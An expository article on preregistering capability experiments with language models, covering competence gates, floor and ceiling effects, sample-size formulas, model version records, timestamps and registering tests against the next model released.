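# Preregistering capability experiments on language models and checking that the tasks are within the models' ability

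## What a capability experiment measures and why the model must be able to do the task

A capability experiment tests what a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) can do, or how a change in conditions affects what it does. For example, it might test whether a model can solve equations, how a different prompt affects its accuracy, or which of its internal parts produce an answer. Preregistration means making a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting the data that will test the hypotheses. This keeps researchers from adjusting the question or the analysis after seeing the results. But preregistration doesn't help if the model gets nearly every question wrong whatever the researcher changes, so the plan also needs a check, fixed in advance, that the task is within the model's ability.

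### An example with arithmetic

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is less accurate at chained arithmetic when it isn't allowed to write out its steps. Each question, or item, gives a starting number and a series of steps. For example, an item might tell the model to start at 7, add 5, multiply by 3, subtract 8, and give the last digit of the result, which is 8. The answer is always one of the ten digits from 0 to 9. The model answers every item under two conditions. In one it may write out its steps before answering (written reasoning, or chain of thought), and in the other it must give only the digit.

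The model's base accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly before the experimental change, which here means when it is allowed to write out its working. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. With ten possible answers, the digits 0 to 9, the chance level is 10% if each digit is the correct answer equally often. If 0 were correct for 30% of the items, a model that always answered 0 would score 30%.

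Now suppose the base accuracy is 12%. If the ban on written working removed all of the model's skill, accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, to the chance level of 10%. With 200 items in each condition, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about three points, so luck alone would often produce a gap of that size in either direction. The researcher would find no clear effect whether written working was vital to the model or useless to it. This is a floor effect, in which accuracy is so close to chance or zero that a further drop, or a difference between conditions, cannot be detected.

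If the model solves a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest, with chance level *c*, its accuracy is *A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. If it loses the skill entirely, its accuracy falls to *c*, so the largest drop that the loss can cause is *A* − *c*. In the arithmetic experiment, where chance is 10%, the largest possible drop is 70 percentage points from a base accuracy of 80% and two points from a base accuracy of 12%.

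A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale, where accuracy is so close to 100% that the experiment cannot detect an improvement or a difference between conditions. If every item had a single step, the model might score 99% both with and without working, and the researcher would learn almost nothing about longer chains.

A researcher can set a competence gate, a rule fixed in advance that a model, task or item must pass before its results count as a test of the hypothesis. For example, the rule might require a base accuracy well above 10%, with the exact threshold chosen before the run. If a model fails the gate, the result is "inconclusive" because the data could not have settled the hypothesis, which is different from evidence that there is no effect. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered preprint on how training affects the ability to combine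 learned parts in new ways, reports two tests for the absence of an effect as uninformative for this reason.

The arithmetic example is invented, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a preprint that compares three models with and without written reasoning, reports a closely similar result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the model Qwen-7B scored 91.1% with written reasoning and 23.1% without it. A 68-point drop is possible only if the model starts with a high score. On a set of school science questions, the same model scored 90.5% either way, which is also informative because its score could have dropped a long way. On programming problems, written reasoning lowered its score, from 74.4% to 45.7%. A gate that tested models only with written reasoning could therefore reject a model that does the task quite well without it.

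### Accuracy as a precondition and accuracy as the outcome

The arithmetic experiment takes it for granted that the model can do the sums and asks what disrupts them. Base accuracy is a precondition there, as it is in research on how models work internally. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its internal parts, hold that such an analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally perform the task well. The methods they compare rely on altered questions. A researcher takes the values that some internal component would have had on an altered question, inserts them while the model processes the original, and sees whether the answer changes. To score a "circuit", a subset of components that supposedly does the task, Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

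*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* measures how strongly the output favours the right answer to the original question over the right answer to the altered one, and "empty" stands for the model with every component disabled. If the whole model cannot do the task, *m*(model) lies close to *m*(empty) and the denominator shrinks towards zero. The ratio then means very little, however good the method. It is the floor effect again, this time as a division by almost nothing.

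The accuracies in *MIB* also show that competence depends on both the model and the task. GPT-2 Small scored 92% at filling in the recipient's name in sentences where one person gives something to another, while Llama-3.1 8B, a far larger and newer model, scored 71%. On multiple-choice questions that state the colour of an object and then ask for it, Llama scored 92% and GPT-2 Small 6%. Picking one of the four letters at random would have given 25%, so GPT-2 Small probably failed to produce an answer letter at all on most items. It is therefore unsuitable for studying the mechanism of answering multiple-choice questions.

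Other experiments test whether the model can do the task at all, so accuracy is the outcome. Suppose the researcher drops the comparison and asks whether current models can do six-step chains without written working. A gate that admits only models scoring at least 50% on this task would make the test circular, because it would exclude the models that cannot do the task, and those models are the evidence for the answer "no".

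The gate has to test something other than chaining, such as whether the model follows the instructions on a trivial item, returns a single digit when the item tells it which one, and gets 7 + 5 and 12 × 3 right as separate questions. If a model passes these checks but gets the chains wrong, it has failed at chaining. Without them, the researcher cannot tell whether the model failed at chaining, the instructions, the answer format or the component arithmetic.

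A low score on a memory test can result from a memory limit or a misunderstood instruction, and telling them apart requires checking whether the model understood the task. Research on the n-back task, a working-memory test from psychology, illustrates the problem. The participant sees a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* positions earlier. GPT-3.5 scored poorly at two and three positions back, and Gong and colleagues concluded that it had a working-memory limit of about three, apparently similar to that of humans. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that even with detailed instructions and demonstrations, low-performing models made errors that fitted a different version of the task, as if they were comparing each letter with the wrong earlier one.

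A gate can also mislead when it overlaps too much with the outcome measure. In the preprint *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared them with humans. They then checked which differences remained among models that reached a minimal level on each task. In operation span, where the participant judges equations and then recalls letters, the models averaged 58% against 76% for humans, but the gap disappeared among models that passed a gate at list length three. However, most of the gates in *CogBattery* use the same trials as the outcome. Where they do, selecting models with good recall will narrow a gap in recall whatever caused it. A model can also pass such a gate without performing well, because the gate requires only a minimal level.

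### Ability and performance

A gate measures performance, the answers that a model gives under particular conditions, but researchers usually want to make claims about ability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, connect the two by proposing that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Trying" here implies nothing about intentions. Their exact version requires some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a method of choosing output words, under which the model's output is reliably a success across questions when being directed at the task best explains that output.

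A researcher can test whether a model is trying in this sense by altering the question. If the model is adding, its answer to 23 + 34 should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gives the right sum for 23 + 34 but fails the test. A model can also pass the test and still add badly. Because passing doesn't require correct answers, researchers can use the test to exclude outputs even when the outcome they are measuring is accuracy. Harding and Sharadin build it into an evaluation procedure in which the researcher runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail a preregistered test of trying, and looks for reliable success among the rest. They add that the evidence is weaker when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

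Their account changes how one should word the hypothesis in the arithmetic example. On their view, written reasoning does not change the attempt but makes it more likely to succeed. A model that scores 85% with written working and 15% without it still has the ability to do chained arithmetic, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough. The experiment measures only whether the model can do the chains without writing anything down, and the preregistered hypothesis should be worded that way.

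The phrase "some set of background conditions" also makes inability hard to prove. A low score with one prompt doesn't rule out success with another, so researchers try elicitation (using prompts, examples, tools or training to bring out an ability the model already has) before they conclude that a model can't do a task.

High scores can also mislead. Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), points out that the demands of a test can hide a model's competence and that shallow heuristics can imitate it. In chained arithmetic, for example, any chain of whole numbers that ends with "multiply by 5" has 0 or 5 as its last digit. A model that uses only the final step and picks one of the two will be right about half the time on those items without chaining any steps. If the set contains enough of them, the model could pass a gate based on a chance level of 10%.

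### Where preregistration and competence gates came from

Medicine made preregistration a formal requirement in response to publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished. According to Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, the United States passed the first law requiring clinical trial registration in 1997. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made registration a condition of publication.

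Psychology took up preregistration in earnest after many of its findings failed to replicate. In the best-known replication attempt, from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Language technology researchers were slower to adopt the practice. For *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive for the term and found four papers. They proposed a list of questions to answer before a study, and Vaccaro has since written a full template for experiments on AI agents. In these experiments, another run costs pennies, so a researcher can easily keep changing the prompt until the expected pattern appears.

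Competence gates have a precedent in Registered Reports, a type of article that psychology journals have offered since 2013. Reviewers judge the question and methods before data collection, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. The journal may therefore have to publish a null result from an experiment that could never have shown an effect. To reduce this risk, AMPPS, a psychology journal devoted to research methods, asks reviewers to judge whether a plan contains enough "outcome-neutral conditions" for the results to be a real test of the hypotheses. Its examples are data free of floor and ceiling effects, positive controls (conditions in which researchers expect success if the set-up works), and checks that the experimental manipulation worked. After data collection, reviewers check whether the data met the approved criteria. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews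 such studies independently of any journal, has a criterion in nearly the same words.

Quality checks must be outcome-neutral, so that nobody can use a failed check to discard an unwelcome result. BMC Biology's *registered reports* policy describes them as "orthogonal to the experimental hypotheses", and Chambers and Tzavella also require them to be independent of the primary outcome measures. The gate in the arithmetic example is neutral towards its hypothesis, since a base accuracy of 80% with working allowed is compatible with both a 70-point drop and no drop. But it shares a measure with the outcome, so a strict reader of Chambers and Tzavella would want the gate to run on a separate set of items. In a study of whether models can do six-step chains, a gate on six-step accuracy fails both requirements, even with a separate set of items.

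## Writing the preregistration

The preregistration for the arithmetic experiment must specify every choice that could change the result, and there are many. Vaccaro illustrates this with anchoring, people's tendency to estimate higher after seeing a high number and lower after seeing a low one. She tested language models for it in 2,430 ways, by combining nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question), three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. For each combination she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1.0.

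A researcher who ran many of these versions and published a few could report that models anchor as humans do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could also pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and call it a robustness check. Some of the spread is probably real, since one model may be more prone to anchoring than another, and Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration. But readers would expect the wording of a system prompt and the treatment of outliers to make little difference, and a published paper rarely shows which alternatives its authors tried.

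### Filling in the fields

Vaccaro's template extends the ordinary preregistration form with fields for the model, its settings, the prompts and the history of the design. For the arithmetic experiment, the main entries might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Forbidding written working lowers accuracy on six-step chains by more than 5 percentage points. |
| Model | One model, under its full dated version name. The script checks the name that comes back with each answer and stops if it changes. |
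| Items | 500 new chains from a program with a recorded random seed. Each digit is the correct answer to 50 of them. All multipliers are 3, 7 or 9. |
| Prompt with working | "Work through the steps. Then write 'Answer:' and the last digit of the result." |
| Prompt without working | "Give the last digit of the result. Write one digit and nothing else." |
| Settings | Temperature 0, any separate reasoning mode off, a new session for each item. Limit of 1,000 tokens with working and 5 without. |
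| Valid output | With working: one digit after the last "Answer:". Without working: one digit and nothing else except spaces. |
| Retries and exclusions | Up to three retries after a connection failure. No retry after an invalid answer, which counts as wrong. No items left out. |
| Competence gate | Before the main run, accuracy with working on 200 separate items must reach a stated threshold. |
| Analysis | The drop in accuracy on the same 500 items, with a 90% confidence interval. The hypothesis is supported if the whole interval lies above 5 points and contradicted if it all lies below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. |
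| Pilot history | Four prompt wordings and two models, tried on 100 items that do not appear in the main run. Results attached. |

The restriction on multipliers removes the last-digit shortcut that comes with multiplying by 5. Multiplying by 2 gives a weaker shortcut because the product can end in only five different digits, while multiplying by 3, 7 or 9 allows all ten.

**Model version.** The name "GPT-4" is not specific enough, because a provider may offer several versions under it. Vaccaro asks for the exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and the version of the provider's interface. She also asks for the date of access, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model that researchers run themselves, she asks for a hash of the weights file (a short code computed from its contents) and for any quantization, which means storing the weights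 at lower precision. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a single-author preprint, used the automatic check shown in the table. The script compared the model name returned after every call with the registered one and aborted if they differed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a report of four preregistered studies of one language model, registered even the graphics card and its driver. The plan allowed one change of card and driver before the first replication call and required the run to stop at any later change.

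Vaccaro says the preregistration should give the prompts word for word, including system messages and worked examples, because small changes in wording or format can alter a model's answers. If the researcher wants to show that the result holds across prompts, the preregistration must list every wording and the paper must report them all.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0 the model picks the likeliest token every time. Some providers don't let users set the temperature, and in those cases Zhang recorded the requested value and accepted the provider's default. The token limit matters especially in the arithmetic experiment. If the model had only 50 tokens when showing its working, it might run out before reaching an answer, and the benefit of working would look smaller than it is. Vaccaro lists unequal "thinking room" among the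 choices that can produce an expected result. In this experiment the answers have to differ in length between conditions, so the researcher should set the limit high enough that it almost never cuts off an answer, and should check this in the pilot. Many recent models also reason in a separate mode before they reply. If that mode stays on, the model can do its working there and the ban on working has no effect.

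**Valid answers.** The program that extracts the answer from the model's text can affect the measured accuracy more than whatever the experiment is studying. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, another single-author preprint, Singh (2026) applied two extraction rules to the same output from one model on the GSM8K word problems. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. This was a small exploratory check on one model, but a gap that large could easily create a false effect or hide a real one.

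The preregistration also needs a rule for scoring invalid answers. Suppose a model scores 80% when it can show its working. When told to answer without working, it starts writing out steps anyway on 100 of the 500 items, and gets 300 of the other 400 right. If the researcher counts the invalid answers as wrong, accuracy is 60%, a drop of 20 points. If the researcher leaves them out, accuracy is 75%, a drop of only 5. Leaving them out may keep only the items the model found easy, while counting them as wrong mixes failures to follow the instruction with errors in arithmetic. Either rule is defensible, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing which gives the more welcome result, and can report the other as a secondary analysis.

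**Sample size.** Because the model answers the same items in both conditions, the number of items needed depends on how often it gets an item right in one condition and wrong in the other. Singh uses this formula for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions:

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √*d* / *m*)²

Here *d* is the share of items on which the two outcomes differ and *m* is the margin, the smallest difference that matters. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of a clear verdict, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. If the pilot suggests that 20% of items will differ and the margin is 5 points, *n* is 495, so the plan has 500. If it suggests 40%, *n* is about 990. This is the number of items needed to rule out a drop of more than 5 points when the true difference is zero. Using the same items in both conditions reduces the number needed. In Singh's comparisons of original and compressed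 models on GSM8K, a margin of 2 points typically required 1,184 paired items, against 2,671 if one treated the two runs as unrelated samples.

The competence gate's threshold depends on the chance level and on the size of the drop the experiment must be able to show. The researcher also has to state in the plan what happens if the model fails the gate. Vaccaro's template allows changes such as easier items, as long as the researcher writes down the rule for those changes beforehand.

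**Pilot history.** Trying out prompts is a normal part of designing an experiment. Vaccaro doesn't discourage it, but she asks researchers to state how many wordings they tried, on which models, and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that happened to show the expected pattern, and a reader who knows about the other fourteen can allow for that. Researchers also need to keep pilot data out of the main analysis. Singh's study used records that were already public, and Singh had looked at two pairs of models before writing the plan. The plan named both pairs, and Singh left their 99 comparisons out of every headline figure.

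### What a timestamp proves

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted timestamp each document they receive, on a system that the researcher doesn't control. The timestamp proves that the plan existed by then, but not that the experiment hadn't already been run. The arithmetic experiment might take ten minutes, so a researcher could run it, look at the results and register a matching prediction the same afternoon. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Signing a false statement would put the researcher's reputation at risk, but the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true.

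Some researchers keep a local record instead. Zhang wrote a hash of the plan at the top of the file and marked that version in Git, a system that stores the history of a set of files. A hash is a code computed from the text, and changing a single character of the plan changes it. Whenever anyone saved a new version to the project, an automatic check recomputed the hash and blocked the change if the result didn't match the hash in the file. Zhang put corrections in a new file with its own hash and left the old file in place.

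Checking the plan against a stored hash guards well against careless or undisclosed edits. It is much weaker as evidence of timing, because the person who controls the files can replace the plan, the hash and the check together, and Git lets users set the date on their own changes. A matching hash proves that two copies of a file are identical, but it proves that the plan is old only if somebody else received the hash at a known time.

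Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, acknowledges that the study's timestamps and hashes are "local records, not a third-party registry". The study predicted how groups of 32 copies of a model would behave when they exchanged messages about whether a claim was true. It predicted that the wrong answer would stop winning once each copy read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average, but the correct side won fewer than half of the runs. Fukushima reported this failure, which makes backdating unlikely because people have little reason to invent a prediction that turns out wrong. The same records would be weaker evidence that a successful prediction had been made in advance.

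Using both methods takes little extra work. *What Does a Harness Repair?* gives an OSF registration, a hash and a Git record for the same plan, so a reader can get the date from the registry and use the hash to check that the file in the project is the registered one. The researchers kept the OSF entry private under an embargo until they posted the paper. Private registration helps researchers who worry that others will take their idea, because the timestamp can later show who had it first, as van Miltenburg and colleagues point out.

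### Running the test on the next model released

Registering an experiment before the model it will test exists can show that the registration came before the data. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) use this idea to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In their procedure, the researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it along with the criteria for eligible future models, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

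To find out how much this helps, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. A result counted as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of them as AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs, and a result counted as manipulated if a model chose it in at least 53%. They ran each task on 20 models from four companies, using 11 configurations that varied the wording, the examples, the temperature and the number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration gave a manipulated result on one model, they tested whether it also gave one on the next model released. It did not in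 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

They also followed their own procedure. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given a manipulated result on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was too new to be on the registered list of pilot models, but using it did not raise the failure rate. Starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before it, five out of five configurations would have failed.

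These percentages are less impressive than they look, because many of the manipulated results were probably luck. With 100 diary pairs, a model that chose at random would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. Of the 184 usable diary scores that Thomas and colleagues publish, 44 reached 53%, so a configuration picked at random would fail on the next model about 76% of the time, close to the 72.7% they found. Only two scores reached 59%, the threshold for significance in a conventional one-sided test. So the diary experiment mainly shows that lucky results don't repeat on a new model. That is still useful, since publishing lucky results is a large part of p-hacking, but it is little evidence about prompts that push every model the same way. The reviews may contain an example of such a prompt. Four of the six manipulated results that survived came from giving the model ten reviews at once, a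 format that raised the share labelled AI on several models in a row.

The procedure also worked in some further checks. It still blocked at least 60% of manipulated results when the researcher deliberately registered the most promising configuration, and at least half when only one company's models were eligible, though some of those groups were small. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diary pairs to create a real difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for an eligible model.

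The next model may be bad at the task or unable to follow the instructions. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend conditions that a third party can check, such as a minimum score on a public benchmark, a maximum price or a set of eligible model families. The researcher can also register surrogate tasks, which are other tasks on named data that the model must pass first. Under a model-abandonment rule, the researcher moves on to the next model if the share of invalid outputs exceeds a set limit. In their own experiment, Thomas and colleagues set this limit at 50% and did not set a minimum benchmark score.

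Together these conditions form a competence gate for a model that nobody has seen yet. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher might plan to use the first general-purpose model from four named companies that scores at least 80% on a specified mathematics benchmark. The surrogate tasks could be returning a requested digit and solving single-step sums. If more than 10% of the model's outputs were invalid, the researcher would move to the next release. None of the conditions may depend on the drop in accuracy itself.

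The procedure can't answer a question about a particular model that already exists, and the next model may be good enough at chained arithmetic to produce a ceiling effect. It also can't stop someone from privately registering many versions and publishing the one that works, although AsPredicted makes this harder by flagging and blocking near-duplicates, and OSF by making registrations public after an embargo. Using a newer model doesn't by itself prevent manipulation either. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a manipulated result in at least one configuration, so a researcher who simply waited for them and then searched the configurations could still have found one.

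### Arguments for and against preregistering

The economist John Horton and his co-authors doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argue that it makes sense in ordinary research, where expense discourages people from running an experiment over and over, but that with language models "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that preregistration can restrain researchers now that expense no longer does. She compares these experiments with reviews of published studies, which are also easy to redo. Researchers now widely preregister those reviews because choosing which studies to include leaves them so much discretion.

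Low cost also lets sceptics rerun the experiment. However, rerunning the code only repeats the choices the authors made, so publishing it is not enough, although many machine-learning researchers think it is. If the authors picked the one prompt in fifty that gave a large drop, the code will give that drop again. A sceptic would have to think of other prompts and pay to test them, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do this. Open code lets readers check whether the result can be reproduced, but they also need to know how the authors arrived at the experiment.

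The objection that a researcher can search first and register afterwards is harder to answer. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic, describes an imaginary case in which Hippocrates has ten brain-injured soldiers and two hypotheses. He sees that only one hypothesis fits the soldiers, registers that one, and never reports the other. The sceptic adds that people may become less willing to mention early explorations once registration is the norm. Vaccaro answers with the pilot-history field, which depends on honesty, though she notes that a written record makes lying riskier. Van Miltenburg and colleagues likewise accept that no form can prevent fraud. Testing on a model released later is the better defence, because it works even if the researcher conceals the search.

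Registration might also discourage exploration. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, which found that knowledge carried over best between languages with similar structures. Its authors could hardly have listed all their findings beforehand. If registered studies seem more trustworthy and get published more easily, supervisors may steer students away from exploratory work. The usual reply is that exploratory research needs no registration as long as researchers label it as exploratory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following it with a registered test on new data. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher might notice that most of the errors involve subtraction. This is worth reporting as an observation, which the researcher could then test on a new set of items.

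Søgaard and colleagues also worry about what happens when a registered prediction fails. In their example, Ann and Bob both expect one method to beat its rivals, and both find that another does better. Ann publishes the result as if she had predicted it. Bob tries more datasets until his preferred method wins. Both behave badly, but Bob does more damage, and having registered his prediction publicly might make him even more determined to confirm it. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers must be free to reclassify a study as exploratory when its prediction fails. Ann could then report her finding openly. Bob's case would require a plan that names the datasets in advance, so that readers could see which ones he had added.

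They also point out that one good result may be enough to show that a method can help, whereas showing that it never helps means testing every reasonable version of it. Preregistration doesn't reduce that work, so a registered failure with one prompt still doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. Vaccaro acknowledges that any single registered design is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests registering a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results.

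There is some evidence that preregistration works in the human sciences, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration may lead to these results by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't, or study different questions.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be required only where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal decision support. They argue that other language research moves quickly and that other researchers soon correct its mistakes. But they assume that reviewers must approve the plan before the experiment starts, and much of the burden they describe comes from the extra reviewing and delay. Filling in a form and uploading it to a registry involves neither, and van Miltenburg and colleagues report that in their experience it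 adds little work. This lighter version is the realistic option for an experiment as small as the arithmetic one.

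## Setting the accuracy threshold

The competence gate in the arithmetic plan, which runs on 200 separate items, still needs an accuracy threshold. A researcher can set one by deciding the smallest effect worth detecting and calculating how accurate the model must be for that effect to show. This is better than picking a round figure such as 50% or 70%.

### Working back from the effect

If forbidding written working removes a fraction *r* of the model's above-chance accuracy, accuracy drops by *r*(*a* − *c*), where *a* is the base accuracy and *c* is the chance level (here 10%). With *r* = 0.5, the drop is 30 percentage points from a base accuracy of 70%, but only 5 points from 20%.

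Small drops take many more items to detect. If each condition has its own items, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed per condition:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *b* is the accuracy after the change. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real drop), *z*₂ is 0.84. If the base accuracy is 20%, *b* is 15% and the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 902 items. If the base accuracy is 70%, *b* is 40% and the formula gives about 40 items.

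The arithmetic plan uses the same items in both conditions, which usually reduces the number. Some chains are so hard that the model gets them wrong with or without working. With separate items, one condition can receive more of the hard chains by bad luck, which creates a difference that has nothing to do with the ban. With the same items, hard chains lower both scores equally. The formula becomes

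*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*d* − (*a* − *b*)²] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *d* is again the share of items on which the two outcomes differ. The table shows both numbers for *r* = 0.5. The last column assumes that every chain the model can solve without working is one it can also solve with working, and that it guesses independently whenever it can't solve a chain.

| Base accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Separate items, per condition | Same items in both conditions |
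|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 15,955 | 14,575 |
| 20% | 15% | 902 | 651 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 | 181 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 | 51 |
| 70% | 40% | 40 | 24 |
| 90% | 50% | 17 | 13 |

Testing both conditions on the same items reduces the number of items needed by 40% when base accuracy is 70%, but by only 9% when it is 12%. This pairing wouldn't reduce the number at all if the outcomes in the two conditions were unrelated. Near chance, most correct answers are lucky guesses, and a lucky guess in one condition doesn't make the model more likely to be right in the other.

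The registered plan is stricter than these calculations, because the hypothesis counts as supported only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies above 5 points. Suppose the two outcomes differ on 40% of the 500 items. The drop then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the true drop must exceed 5 points by about two and a half standard errors, which makes 12 points. If *D* is this smallest drop that the experiment can reliably confirm, the base accuracy has to satisfy

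*a* ≥ *c* + *D*/*r*.

If the researcher only needs to detect the loss of half the above-chance accuracy, the threshold is 10% + 12%/0.5, or 34%. Detecting the loss of a fifth requires a threshold of 10% + 12%/0.2, or 70%, which would be needlessly strict for detecting the loss of half. The plan should state the value of *r* and why a smaller effect wouldn't matter, since the threshold depends on *r*.

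### Higher floors and upper limits

The formula uses the chance level of 10% as the floor, but a model may be able to score higher than that without doing the task. If always answering 0 would score 30%, the researcher should set *c* to 30%, which raises the threshold for detecting the loss of a fifth from 70% to 90%.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar argument about probes, which are small predictors trained to read some quantity out of a model's internal values. It compares each probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs alone predict the quantity, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. In one experiment, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information for the model to represent, not because the model had become worse at representing the quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82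 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's score went from 78% to 82% of the way from floor to ceiling.

Drops in task accuracy need the same adjustment as probe scores. A 12-point drop removes half of the above-chance accuracy of a model that starts at 34%, but a fifth for one that starts at 70%. Anyone comparing models with different base accuracies should therefore report *r* as well as the drop in points.

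Some experiments also need an upper limit on the base accuracy *a*. If a change corrects a fraction *g* of the model's errors, accuracy rises by *g*(1 − *a*), so a rise of at least *D* requires a base accuracy no higher than 1 − *D*/*g*. For a 12-point rise and *g* = 0.5, the limit is 76%. A researcher who wants to be able to detect either a loss of half the above-chance accuracy or a correction of half the errors would look for a base accuracy between 34% and 76%.

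An upper limit on base accuracy can be useful even when the researcher expects only a drop. The table assumes that *r* stays the same, so higher accuracy always looks better in it. But when accuracy is near the ceiling, as with single-step sums, the ban would probably barely reduce it. Longer chains would lower the base accuracy and give the ban more chance to have an effect.

### How often a gate gives the wrong verdict

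A gate score is an estimate from a limited number of items, so a suitable model can fail and an unsuitable one can pass. A model with a true accuracy of 72% will fail a 70% gate about 29% of the time on 100 items, 24% on 200 and 7% on 1,000. In one preregistered study, the score was 0.6988, just below the floor of 0.70.

Under the simplest rule, the model passes if its score reaches the threshold. A stricter rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the threshold. With a 70% threshold and a one-sided 95% bound, the stricter rule requires 151 correct answers out of 200 (75.5%) or 724 out of 1,000 (72.4%). The table gives the approximate chance of passing under each rule.

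| True accuracy | Score, 200 items | Lower bound, 200 items | Score, 1,000 items | Lower bound, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 70% | 53% | 5% | 51% | 5% |
| 72% | 76% | 15% | 93% | 40% |
| 75% | 96% | 47% | over 99% | 97% |
| 80% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

The lower bound makes false passes rare, but even with 1,000 items it rejects a model with 72% accuracy more than half the time. Which rule is better depends on which mistake is worse. In the arithmetic experiment, passing a model with 65% accuracy does little harm. If it lost a fifth of its above-chance accuracy, the drop would be 11 points instead of 12, and the chance of a clear result would be about 68% instead of 80%. Wrongly rejecting the only model under study would do more harm, so the simple rule is reasonable, and the plan could require "at least 140 of 200 correct".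 The lower bound is better when the conclusion itself depends on the model being competent, as when a researcher wants to explain how a model does a task. With 200 items, it still passes a model with 80% accuracy about 95% of the time.

These figures assume one attempt. If the researcher tries five prompts, each on a fresh set of 200 items, and keeps the best, a model whose true accuracy is 65% with every prompt has about a 34% chance of passing at least once, compared with 8% for a single try. The researcher therefore has to specify in the plan how many prompts they may try, and should use the base accuracy from the main run in the analysis, because a score that passed the threshold is likely to be a little too high.

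Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, report a probe that passed their threshold with a result they tell readers to treat as noise. They trained probes to predict, from a model's state before it answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree with each other. A probe passed if, at one or more of the depths they tried in the network, it scored at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and beat some simple baselines. On the hardest mathematics questions, the probe for the smallest model failed when they tried five depths and passed when they tried 21. The passing score was based on 16 items. On 12 fresh items, the same probe scored 0.33, worse than chance.

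### Predicting accuracy instead of measuring it

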